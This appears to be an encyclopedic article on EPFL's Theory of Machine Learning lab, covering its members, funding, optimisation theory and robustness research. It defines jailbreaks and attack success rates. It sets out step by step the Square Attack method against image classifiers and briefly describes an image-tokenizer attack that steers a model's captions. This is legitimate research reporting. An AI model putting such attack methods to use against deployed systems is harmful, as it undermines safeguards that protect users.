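# The EPFL Theory of Machine Learning Lab and Its Research on Language-Model Robustness

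## What is the lab, and who has worked in it?

The Theory of Machine Learning laboratory (TML) is a research group at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Nicolas Flammarion, a professor of computer science who joined EPFL in 2019, leads it. Its members prove theorems about how machine-learning models learn, usually on models simple enough to analyze exactly, and study how models fail under attack. At first they mostly attacked image classifiers. Since 2024 they have also worked on language models, and the lab is now probably better known outside its field for bypassing those models' safeguards than for its theorems.

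Language-model robustness may seem an odd subject for this lab, because EPFL lists Flammarion in its computer science theory group, alongside specialists in complexity and cryptography. The mathematics is part of the explanation, since training a model and attacking one are both optimisation problems. The rest is the background of the lab's researchers, especially two who learned to attack image classifiers before they turned to language models.

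### Basic concepts

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers that loss in small steps, each computed from a random batch of the data. Each step replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss on that batch, ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size.

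Generalisation is a trained model's performance on data it did not see in training. Modern networks have so many parameters that many different settings fit the training data equally well, but some generalise much better than others. Much of the lab's theory concerns which settings SGD reaches.

An attacker changes the input and leaves the model's parameters alone. For an image x, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that maximizes the loss on x + δ without changing any pixel value by more than a small amount ε. The result is called an adversarial example, an input changed slightly and deliberately so that the model gets it wrong. According to Aalto University's *The research puzzle of when humans and AI don't see eye to eye*, a few pixels of noise can make a network mistake a dog for a bird, and a sticker on a traffic sign can cause a self-driving car to crash.

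Attackers of language models usually want a forbidden answer rather than a wrong label. Developers fine-tune these models to decline harmful requests, a process called refusal training. This makes a model less likely to answer, but it may still have the knowledge to do so. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. It may be a rewording, an invented setting or a string of characters that looks like nonsense.

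Researchers who test hundreds of requests use a judge to decide which answers count as harmful. The judge is either a fixed rule or, more often, a second language model that reads both the request and the answer. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer that the judge counts as harmful. A lenient judge raises this rate, so rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies used comparable judges.

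An adaptive attack is designed for the specific model or defence under test. A defence can stop every published attack and still fail against someone who has studied how it works, so a low success rate from ready-made attacks is weak evidence of safety.

### Flammarion's career and views

Flammarion received his doctorate in 2017 from the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, where Alexandre d'Aspremont and Francis Bach advised him. According to EPFL's profile *Nicolas Flammarion*, he was then a postdoctoral fellow at UC Berkeley, hosted by Michael I. Jordan. His thesis won the 2018 prize of the Fondation Mathématique Jacques Hadamard for the best doctorate in optimisation.

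The board of the Swiss federal institutes appointed him a tenure-track assistant professor in 2019. EPFL's *Two IC professors appointed* (2019) described his subject as the design, analysis and optimisation of sampling procedures for machine learning, and did not mention attacks or safety. The board promoted him to associate professor in 2026, although his EPFL profile still listed the old title that September. EPFL (2026) described his research very differently, as aiming to give AI language models a solid scientific basis that would make them more efficient, cheaper, more secure and more reliable.

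His account of why theory matters has changed less. In a 2021 EPFL interview, *Trying to understand the world really drives me*, he said that image classifiers had reached superhuman performance, but "theoretically we barely understand how they do what they do". A paper on accelerated optimisation that he co-authored had just won an Outstanding Paper Award at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. He also described adding a lecture on ethics and fairness that year to the master's course in machine learning he helps to run, the largest on the campus. He added it because many people had assumed that an algorithm's decision must be neutral, when algorithms are "only as good as their input".

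Four years later, a former and a current member of the lab won prizes for work on safety and on interpretability. Flammarion told EPFL (2025) that the awards highlight "how important it is to ground today's AI progress in theory". Applying this to safety, he said that both projects take a rigorous theoretical approach and still produce results that can inform how people build and deploy current systems. His emphasis on theory fits some of the lab's work better than the rest, because benchmarks and jailbreaks are empirical results whose value does not depend on a theorem.

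### Students, postdocs and where they went

The lab recruits mathematicians as well as computer scientists. A 2022 advertisement, *Postdoctoral Positions at EPFL in Theoretical Machine Learning*, invited candidates from machine learning, optimisation, statistics, theoretical computer science and applied mathematics, including probability and partial differential equations.

In September 2026 Flammarion's doctoral students were Francesco D'Angelo, Hristo Papazov, Mikhail Terekhov, Gizem Yüce and Oguz Kaan Yüksel. A March 2026 version of Flammarion's profile also listed Mark Rofin. EPFL's staff directory listed Marc Jourdan in a research post in the lab in May 2026. D'Angelo first studied how weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters small, affects generalisation. He has since moved to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to identify the computations a network's weights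 perform. He trains transformers, the network type behind today's language models, on synthetic tasks and tries to reverse-engineer the circuits that let them learn from examples in their input.

Four people have completed doctorates at EPFL under Flammarion: Maksym Andriushchenko, Scott Pesme and Maria-Luiza Vladarean in 2024, and Aditya Varre in 2026. Andriushchenko did the most to take the lab into safety. His thesis, *Understanding Generalization and Robustness in Modern Deep Learning*, covered more efficient methods of adversarial training (training on attacked inputs so that the model learns to withstand them), attacks that need few queries to the target model, and RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. It also studied sharpness, meaning how fast the training loss rises when the parameters move slightly, a topic directly relevant to the lab's theory. Andriushchenko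 found that many popular measures of sharpness mostly reflect the training settings rather than generalisation, which many researchers had hoped sharpness would predict.

Maksym Andriushchenko joined the ELLIS Institute Tübingen in September 2025 to build a group on AI safety and alignment, and is also affiliated with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He also supervises at MATS, a mentoring programme for safety research. His MATS page lists dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring and deception among his topics.

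Francesco Croce came to Lausanne as a postdoc after finishing his doctorate in 2023 and stayed for two years. He had already helped develop RobustBench and AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on image classifiers. Croce reports that in September 2025 NeurIPS accepted OS-Harm, a safety benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer. The next month he became an assistant professor at Aalto University in Finland, where he studies the robustness of models that handle both images and text.

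The theorists have mostly gone to French institutions. Pesme defended a thesis on diagonal linear networks, a highly simplified kind of network for which the lab has proved many of its results, and has been a postdoc at Inria in Grenoble since October 2024. Loucas Pillaud-Vivien was a postdoc in the lab from 2020 to 2022, then worked in New York, and became an assistant professor at the École des Ponts in 2024, according to Pillaud-Vivien's *About me*. Etienne Boursier, another alumnus, wrote at least six papers with Flammarion between 2022 and 2025. Boursier's *Publications by Topic* lists them under training dynamics, loss landscapes and learning across several tasks. Vladarean, whose earlier papers were with the EPFL professor Volkan Cevher, has left EPFL.

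A good deal of the lab's expertise in attacks comes from Tübingen. Matthias Hein, who leads a machine-learning group at the university there, was Andriushchenko's master's advisor and supervised Croce's doctorate from 2018 to 2023. Croce worked on the adversarial robustness of vision models in those years, according to the Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus*. Andriushchenko now has his own group in the same city. The lab's ties with ETH Zurich and the University of Pennsylvania are more recent and centre on language models. Florian Tramèr at ETH and researchers at Penn worked with Flammarion, Andriushchenko and Croce on JailbreakBench, a 2024 benchmark for jailbreak attacks.

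### Funding and awards

Flammarion received a Google Trust & Safety Research Award in 2024. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, also supports his project to develop safety judges for language-model agents and strict tests of the judges' accuracy and robustness. Schmidt Sciences' *Nicolas Flammarion* lists the grant under Science of Trustworthy AI, a programme previously called AI Safety Science. Judges matter because every attack success rate depends on one. Agents are harder to judge than chatbots because the harm may lie in a sequence of actions rather than in one answer.

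Other money went to individual students. Google awarded D'Angelo a PhD fellowship in 2025 that pays his salary for two years and gives him a mentor at the company. Andriushchenko held doctoral fellowships from Google and from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. His thesis won the Patrick Denantes Memorial Prize for the best thesis in EPFL's computer science department and then the 2025 PhD award from ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

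The largest published sum is the $1,000,000 that Coefficient Giving granted to Maksym Andriushchenko, an alumnus, rather than to the lab, for research on AI safety. ELLIS Institute Tübingen announced the grant in January in *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving* (2026).

### Research since the 2025 departures

Andriushchenko and Croce left within about a month of each other. Flammarion has continued to publish on the reliability and robustness of AI models, partly with the two of them, who co-author from their new posts. Two papers from February 2026 are collaborations of this kind, and neither is about jailbreaks. A third paper, from April, was written entirely at EPFL and is about the theory of training.

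*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026), the first of the February papers, tests how often language models make unsupported factual claims. Its two lead authors are at EPFL, and their co-authors are Flammarion and Andriushchenko. The team wrote 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming, and had a second model ask two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside programming, the model under test had to cite a source for every factual claim. A judge then picked out individual claims, searched the web, opened the cited documents in full, and checked whether each source existed and whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination.

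Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model when the study was done, had a hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode had rates of 53.8% and 38.2%. Search prevented most invented references. On the research questions, it cut GPT-5.2's reference failures from 28.1% to 6.4%, but in 51.6% of claims the cited source still did not support what the model had written. Newer models have replaced both, so these rates apply only to models from around early 2026.

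The judge may stay useful longer than the scores. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates label more than 120 claims by hand, which took about ten hours. The judge agreed with their consensus on whether a source supports a claim 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE, an older tool that reads only search-result snippets. The two postgraduates agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The sample is small and comes only from research questions, and the judge assesses factual support rather than harm, but Flammarion's Schmidt project faces much the same validation problem.

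The other February paper, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026), returns to adversarial examples. It studies the tokenizer, which turns an image into a sequence of codes from a fixed list so that a language model can process it much as it processes words. Bhagwatkar and Rish work at Mila in Montreal, and their co-authors are Flammarion and Croce. Their attack needs neither the correct label nor access to the language model. It looks for a small perturbation that pushes the tokenizer's internal representation of the image as far as possible from the original, until the codes change. The same approach can steer an image's codes towards those of another image, so that the language model produces a caption the attacker has chosen.

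A classifier using the UniTok tokenizer reached 99.2% accuracy on a simple ten-class image set. Attacks on the whole classifier that changed each pixel by at most 2 steps out of 255 reduced its accuracy to zero. Bhagwatkar and colleagues then fine-tuned the tokenizer's encoder on attacked images and left every other component unchanged. One version raised accuracy under the same attack to 91.5% but lowered accuracy on clean images to 97.8%. On ImageNet, a much harder set, the same version reached only 40.3% under attack, and its clean accuracy fell from 67.3% to 58.3%.

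The April paper concerns fine-tuning, the stage at which developers turn a raw language model into an assistant. Other researchers had reported in 2025 that longer pretraining can improve the raw model but cause it to lose more of its general abilities during fine-tuning. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, examined the learning rate as a possible cause. They fine-tuned four models, each with a billion parameters, at a range of learning rates and compared them at the same training loss. The models fine-tuned at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had turned further away from those of the raw model.

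Doubling a step roughly doubles how far the representations move, but it less than doubles the fall in the loss. A model that takes large steps therefore drifts further by the time it reaches any given loss. Sharpness makes this worse. In gradient descent on ordinary networks, sharpness tends to climb to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stay there, so a lower learning rate allows greater sharpness. Pretraining usually ends with a falling learning rate, which would leave the model sharper and easier for fine-tuning to disturb. Rofin and colleagues caution that nobody has definitively proved that large language models follow this pattern, because they train with different optimisers and typically see each piece of data only once. Refusal training is also fine-tuning, so the mechanism could matter for safeguards, though the tests measured general ability and not refusals.

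## What has the lab shown about how training picks one solution among many?

When many parameter settings fit the training data equally well, the size of the initial weights and the size and noise of the training steps all affect which setting training reaches. The lab has proved this in detail for very small networks and has tested related ideas on ordinary image classifiers and language models. Flammarion's earliest work was on an easier problem, where the main question is how fast a method reaches the answer.

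### Getting to the answer faster

Least-squares regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs and minimises the squared errors. Its loss is quadratic, shaped like a bowl, so gradient descent cannot get stuck. After n steps, the gap between the loss and its minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Gradient descent has two classic improvements. Averaging takes the mean of all the parameter settings visited so far, which smooths out the noise from random batches. Acceleration, which Yurii Nesterov introduced in 1983, carries part of each step into the next. It improves the rate to 1/n² but is more sensitive to noise.

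Flammarion and Bach (2015), in *From Averaging to Acceleration, There is Only a Step-size*, showed that on quadratic losses the two methods are the same recursion with different settings. Let θ* be the best parameters and let eₙ = n(θₙ − θ*), the error after n steps multiplied by n. If the matrix H describes the curvature of the loss, both methods follow

eₙ₊₁ = (I − aH)eₙ + (I − bH)(eₙ − eₙ₋₁).

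Averaging sets a to zero and b to the learning rate, while acceleration sets both to the learning rate. If eₙ stays bounded, the error shrinks like 1/n, and the excess loss, which depends on the square of the error, shrinks like 1/n². Proving fast convergence therefore only requires showing that a simple linear system stays bounded. Values of a between the two extremes give methods that quickly reduce the effect of the starting point and still tolerate noise.

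The error of such a method has one part left over from the starting point and another caused by noise. With d parameters, the best rates for the two parts are proportional to 1/n² and d/n. Earlier methods had achieved one or the other, but *Harder, Better, Faster, Stronger Convergence Rates for Least-Squares Regression* (Dieuleveut, Flammarion and Bach, 2016) showed that averaging an accelerated method achieves both.

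Nesterov's acceleration works for any smooth convex loss, not only quadratic ones, and the prize-winning paper of 2021 gave a new version of it. The original method keeps two running estimates and alternates between mixing them and taking gradient steps, a pattern that is hard to motivate. The "continuized" version that Even, Berthier and colleagues (2021) present in *A Continuized View on Nesterov Acceleration for Stochastic Gradient Descent* mixes the two estimates continuously and takes gradient steps at random times, on average one per unit of time. Ordinary calculus applies to its average behaviour. The expected excess loss at time t is at most 2L‖z₀ − x*‖²/t², where L bounds the curvature and ‖z₀ − x*‖ is the initial distance from the optimum. Nesterov's bound has the same form, with the number of steps in place of t. A computer can run the continuized process exactly, whereas earlier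 continuous-time versions introduced approximation errors. The NeurIPS programme chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Award Recipients*, called the analysis "arguably easier to understand" than its predecessors.

The random times are also useful in gossip algorithms, where computers in a network find the average of their values by communicating only with their neighbours, in pairs and at random moments. Ordinary acceleration requires a count of all the exchanges so far, which none of the computers has, but they can share a clock. Even and colleagues gave the first rigorous proof of acceleration in this setting. None of these guarantees covers neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

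### A small example of implicit bias

Suppose the training data consist of a single input x = (1, 2) with the target y = 2. A linear model with weights β = (β₁, β₂) fits this point exactly whenever β₁ + 2β₂ = 2, so infinitely many weight vectors fit it. The one with the smallest squared length is (0.4, 0.8). The one with the smallest sum of absolute values is (0, 1), which ignores the first coordinate of the input. Both have zero training loss, but for a new input (3, 1) the first weight vector predicts 2 and the second predicts 1.

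Gradient descent on β, started from zero, always reaches (0.4, 0.8), the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly, even though nothing in the loss favours short vectors. Every gradient is a multiple of the input (1, 2), so β can only move along the line through zero and (1, 2), which contains just one exact solution. This is an example of implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to reach one particular solution when many fit the data equally well.

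Researchers often prefer a sparse solution, in which most of the weights are zero. If only a few of a hundred measurements affect the outcome, a sparse solution is more likely to identify them and to predict new cases well.

The simplest network in which training can go either way is the diagonal linear network. It writes each weight as a product, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, or β = u⊙v for short, and trains u and v instead of β. The predictions are still linear in the input, but training behaves differently. In gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small, each weight changes at the rate

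dβᵢ/dt = −(uᵢ² + vᵢ²) ∂L/∂βᵢ.

If u and v start large, the factor in brackets stays nearly the same for every weight throughout training, and the network behaves like ordinary regression. If they start small, the factor grows along with the weight, so any weight that grows faster at first gets further ahead of the others. In the example, the second input is twice the first, so β₂ starts with twice the gradient and, when the initial values are small, fits the data almost alone.

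Blake Woodworth and colleagues, from outside the lab, derived a formula for the exact end point. If each uᵢ starts at √2·α and each vᵢ at zero, gradient flow reaches the exact solution that minimises a particular function of β. This function is close to a multiple of the sum of absolute values for small α, and of the squared length for large α. In the example, the end point is about (0.38, 0.81) for α = 1, (0.07, 0.97) for α = 0.1 and (0.007, 0.996) for α = 0.01. Training takes longer when α is small because it starts close to zero, a saddle point of the loss where the gradient vanishes.

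### What noise and large steps add

With only one data point there is nothing for SGD to sample. With more, its random batches add noise, and Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, worked out what the noise does. They proved that SGD reaches the solution that noiseless training would have reached from a smaller initialisation. For each weight, the effective initial size is

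α_eff = α · exp(−2ηcS),

where η is the learning rate, c is the mean square of the corresponding input, and S is the training loss added up over the whole of training. A smaller effective size means a sparser solution. It also follows, rather surprisingly, that slower training gives a better solution, because S is then larger.

The proof depends on the form of SGD's noise, which is proportional to the weights it disturbs and fades as the loss approaches zero. The proof would fail for noise that was equally strong in every direction.

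To test the formula, Pesme and colleagues generated 40 examples with 100 inputs each, of which only five affected the outcome. SGD's solutions predicted new data better than those of full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the data at every step. When they calculated α_eff from an SGD run and started full-batch gradient descent from that value, it ended at almost the same solution as SGD. The theorem covers a simplified case: a diagonal linear network, data that some set of weights fits perfectly, and a continuous-time model of SGD with a small enough learning rate. It holds with high probability rather than for every run.

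*(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) replaced the continuous-time model with the actual algorithm and its finite steps, which allowed the learning rate to be studied. The paper reports that large steps help SGD find sparse solutions but can stop full-batch gradient descent from finding them. In its main illustration, with 20 examples, 30 inputs and three nonzero weights, larger steps reduced the error on new data for SGD and increased it for gradient descent.

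Each gradient step reduces the effective initial size of a weight by an amount that depends on the square of its gradient, and a smaller effective size biases training against using that weight. Full-batch gradients are largest on the few weights that the sparse solution needs, so large steps penalise those weights most. Single-example gradients are noisy enough to spread the penalty almost evenly, which pushes training towards the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. Even and colleagues proved convergence only up to a certain learning rate. Above that rate, where the effects are strongest, their explanation relies on experiments and informal argument.

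Real networks provide similar evidence. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The test error ranged from 12% to 35%, depending on the learning rate and when they lowered it. With large steps, the training loss soon settled at a roughly constant level, but the longer they let this phase run, the better the final network generalised.

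Andriushchenko and colleagues propose that SGD bounces between the sides of a valley in the loss. Because the loss stays high, so does the noise, which slowly switches off features the network does not need. When the learning rate drops, the network fits the data with the remaining features. They proved that the bouncing occurs for a model with a single parameter. They conjecture that the noise favours sparse features in deep networks, and their experiments support this.

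### Early alignment in ReLU networks

Diagonal linear networks have no nonlinearity, so they can represent only linear functions. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons is closer to those used in practice. It computes h(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x). Each neuron responds only to inputs on one side of a plane, and its weight vector wⱼ determines which side.

When all the weights start very small, the neurons turn quickly but hardly grow in the first phase of training, because a change that is tiny in absolute terms is large compared with a tiny weight vector. In *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) proved that by the end of this phase almost every neuron that still responds to any data has lined up with one of a few directions determined by the data. The phase lasts for a time proportional to ln(1/λ), where λ is the initial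 scale of the weights. Earlier researchers had described the effect with heuristic arguments for infinitely small weights, whereas this proof covers small but finite initial weights and quite general data, although it still assumes infinitely small steps.

A network with thousands of neurons pointing in a handful of directions acts like a simpler network with only a handful of neurons. The drawback is that fitting some data may require a neuron pointing in a direction where none remain. A ReLU neuron passes no gradient for inputs on its inactive side, so training may be unable to restore one. Boursier and Flammarion constructed a simple dataset on which this happens, and training never fits it, even with infinitely many neurons and unlimited time. This was unexpected because earlier theorems had shown that very wide networks reach zero training loss.

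The same failure can be an advantage when the data are noisy. In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) studied targets that follow a linear rule plus random errors. A network that fits every target exactly also fits the errors. They proved that with at least on the order of d³ log d examples, where d is the number of input variables, a network of any width ends close to the ordinary least-squares solution. It does not reach zero training loss, and its predictions on new data are nearly optimal. With few examples, there may be too many directions for this simplification to occur. The complete proof assumes a restricted model of the data, small initial weights and infinitely small training steps.

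It is unclear how much of this carries over to deep networks. Experimenters have seen early alignment in larger networks, but extending the theory beyond two layers seems to be "widely open", according to *Compressive Sensing* (2026), an overview by outside researchers.

In related work, the lab studied meta-learning, which trains a network on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Yüksel, Boursier and Flammarion proved that ANIL, a method that adapts only the last layer to each task, finds the structure the tasks share even when the hidden layer is wider than necessary. Their proof assumes a two-layer linear network and infinitely many tasks.

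### Does sharpness predict generalisation?

A popular explanation for the success of large steps is that they lead to flat regions of the loss, where solutions generalise better. However, sharpness depends on how the parameters are scaled, even when the predictions stay the same. For example, the loss ½(uv − 1)² is zero at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), where uv = 1, so the predictions are identical. The largest curvature at these points is u² + v², which is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second. Adaptive sharpness, a newer measure, avoids this problem by scaling each parameter's perturbation to that parameter's size.

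Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues tested several versions of adaptive sharpness in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023). They compared models trained with different settings in four setups: image classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, the image-and-text model CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, and the language model BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. As in Andriushchenko's thesis, sharpness correlated with the training settings rather than with generalisation. A higher learning rate, for example, was associated with better generalisation in some setups and worse in others. In several cases, the sharper models even made fewer errors on data unlike their training data. These results count against sharpness as a general indicator of generalisation, though a measure adapted to the data might still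 work.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that often improves generalisation. At each step, SAM first moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, then uses the gradient found there to update the original parameters. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) that the usual justification, based on flatness, was incomplete. SAM worked well when it calculated the first move separately for small batches, but helped little when it used the whole dataset, although the whole-dataset version is closer to the theory. They also showed that the small-batch version favours sparser solutions in diagonal linear networks. SAM's success is therefore not good evidence that flatness itself causes generalisation.

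### What weight decay does

Weight decay shrinks all the parameters slightly at every training step. The textbook reason for using it is that smaller parameters mean a simpler model, which is less likely to overfit. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2024), D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues questioned this explanation and found that weight decay has different effects in image models and language models.

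Image classifiers see the same pictures many times, so overfitting is a risk. Even so, D'Angelo and colleagues found that weight decay mattered mainly through its effect on training. Together with a large learning rate, it keeps the loss flat and SGD noise active for longer, as in the ResNet experiments above.

Language models usually train on each piece of text about once, so they have little opportunity to overfit. D'Angelo and colleagues tested weight decay mainly on GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model trained on a public collection of web pages. Weight decay lowered the training loss, which methods for preventing overfitting don't normally do. They attribute this to its effect on the size of the training steps relative to the weights. Weight decay also prevented sudden training failures in bfloat16, a low-precision number format that saves memory. Today's models are much larger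 than GPT-2 small, so the size of these effects may differ in them.

### How transformers learn in stages

Since about 2024, the lab's theorists have applied the same approach to transformers. In a transformer, units called attention heads determine which earlier words, or tokens, the model uses to predict the next one. During training, the loss often stays level for a long time and then drops suddenly as a new ability appears.

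One such ability comes from the induction head, a circuit that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion studied a harder version in *Selective Induction Heads* (2025). In their sequences, each token depends on one earlier token, but the distance back to it changes from one sequence to the next, so the model must work out the distance from the sequence before it can copy. They built by hand a three-layer, attention-only transformer that does this, and found that trained transformers also learn the task. The construction proves that a transformer can implement such a solution, but not that training will always find it.

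Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, studied the long plateaus in training loss. In an n-gram model, the next token depends only on the previous n − 1 tokens. A good predictor finds earlier places in the sequence where those same n − 1 tokens appeared and counts what followed. When a transformer learns a 4-gram task, its loss plateaus near the level of a predictor that uses no context, then one that uses the previous token, then one that uses the previous two.

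They proved that these simpler predictors are near-stationary points, where the gradient almost vanishes. Consider a model that uses only the last token and predicts as well as possible from it. Its remaining errors depend on older tokens. If every small parameter change would alter its predictions only through the last token, these changes cannot correct those errors, and their effects on the loss average out to zero. The gradient then provides almost no information about how to improve the model. The theorem covers a two-layer, attention-only transformer with several parts fixed in advance, and the gradient reaches zero only in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. The theorem explains why training slows down at these points but not how long it takes to leave them.

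In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) followed the individual attention heads through these stages. In their main experiment, the next token depended on the previous twelve, divided into three groups of unequal importance, and the transformer had three heads. All three heads first concentrated on the most important group. Then one moved to the second group while the others adjusted to compensate, and eventually each head had its own group.

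Small initial differences between the heads make this possible. In a simplified version of the model, heads that started out identical stayed identical, and the model learned only the first pattern. Yüksel and colleagues proved parts of this account for a simpler regression task, assuming unlimited data, infinitely small steps and heads that start out almost identical. Their experiments used standard single-block transformers, which are far smaller than any practical language model.

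The amount of data also affected how many stages the model completed. With 600 training sequences, it put most of its weight on the two most important groups and very little on the third, even after it had begun to fit noise. In this case, stopping training early gave a simpler predictor that relied on the most important positions, even without an explicit instruction to ignore the rest.

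## How does the lab test whether a model withstands attack?

Nobody can check every small change to an image, so researchers measure a classifier's robustness by attacking it. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under attack. A weak attack misses adversarial examples that a stronger one would find, so the measured accuracy can be too high but never too low.

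Many defences have looked strong only because they disabled the usual attacks. For example, if a classifier rounds off pixel values before processing them, the gradient of the loss is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow even though adversarial examples still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking, and one of the lab's early attacks gets around it.

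### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) attacks image classifiers without using gradients. The attacker cannot see inside the classifier but can submit an image and read the score for each class. The method is random search, an optimisation technique from 1963. It tries a random change to the image and keeps it only if it lowers the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Once the margin falls below zero, the classifier gets the image wrong and the attack stops.

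In the version that limits the change to each pixel value to ε, the steps are:

1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide to the image. In each stripe, every colour channel goes up or down by ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. It covers about 5% of the image at first and gets smaller on a fixed schedule.
3. Inside the square, set each colour channel to its original value plus ε or minus ε, again at random.
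4. Query the classifier. Keep the new image if the margin has fallen, discard it otherwise, and return to step 2.

The squares suit convolutional networks, whose first layer applies small square filters across the image. For a given number of changed pixels, a square completely covers more filter positions than any other shape, so it can disturb that layer more. On a ResNet-50, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares and 339 with the same number of pixels scattered at random.

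Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack against three networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They allowed at most 10,000 queries per image and set ε to 5% of the brightness range. Bandits and SignHunter are earlier attacks that also use only the classifier's scores. The averages include only successful attacks.

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 957 queries, 3.4% failed | 727 queries, 1.4% failed | 394 queries, 2.0% failed |
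| SignHunter | 471 queries, 1.0% failed | 129 queries, 0.1% failed | 95 queries, 0.3% failed |
| Square Attack | 197 queries, 0.3% failed | 73 queries, 0.0% failed | 31 queries, 0.0% failed |

On VGG-16 the median was a single query, so the initial stripes were often enough.

Square Attack also showed that some defences were weaker than gradient attacks had suggested. The standard gradient attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps and pulls the image back whenever it exceeds the limit. Against one run of PGD, a digit classifier with a defence called clean logit pairing kept 62.4% accuracy. Ten thousand PGD runs from different starting points reduced this to 4.1% but required a great deal of computation. A single run of Square Attack reduced it to 6.1%. On a well-known adversarially trained digit classifier, Square Attack left 88.25% accuracy, close to the 88.13% left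 by the best gradient attack.

### Fast adversarial training and its collapse

Attacks also matter during training. Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average of

max ℓ(x + δ, y; θ), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε,

where ℓ is the loss on image x with label y. Finding the worst δ with ten steps of PGD for every image makes training slow. The fast gradient sign method takes only one step:

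δ = ε · sign(∇ₓℓ(x, y; θ)).

If the loss is linear near x, this one step raises it as much as any permitted change can. A change δ then raises the loss by the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ, where g is the gradient, and each product is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. With g = (3, −1) and ε = 0.1, the step is δ = (0.1, −0.1), which raises the loss by 0.4.

A network's loss is close to linear over such short distances at the start of training, but it may later curve sharply. If it does, the gradient at x is a poor guide to the loss nearby, and the one-step attack no longer finds the worst point. The network can then learn to handle the points this attack produces while remaining vulnerable elsewhere.

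*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a sudden failure in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Around the 23rd pass through the data, the model's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while its accuracy under the one-step attack used in training jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Anyone testing it only with the one-step attack would have seen a great improvement. Earlier researchers had named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

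To measure the curvature, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if the loss is linear and about 0 if the gradients are unrelated. The average cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse. It also fell in a network with one layer and four filters, where one filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplified noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible in deep networks.

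The usual remedy was to start the one-step attack from a random point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this helps mainly by shortening the perturbation, which keeps the linear approximation more accurate, rather than by making the attacks more varied, as had been assumed. A step of 7/255 without the random start worked about as well. At ε = 10/255, training with the random start collapsed too.

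Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

Ω = E[1 − cos(∇ₓℓ(x, y; θ), ∇ₓℓ(x + η, y; θ))],

where E is the average over images and over random perturbations η with entries between −ε and ε. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way. It therefore discourages the curvature that makes the one-step attack fail. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, averaged over five training runs, with accuracy under attack measured by 50-step PGD from ten starting points.

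| Training attack | Clean, ε = 8/255 | Attacked, ε = 8/255 | Clean, ε = 16/255 | Attacked, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 85.2% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| One step, random start | 84.3% | 45.1% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| One step with GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 28.9% |
| Two steps | 82.2% | 48.4% | 68.7% | 9.9% |
| Ten steps | 81.9% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 33.2% |

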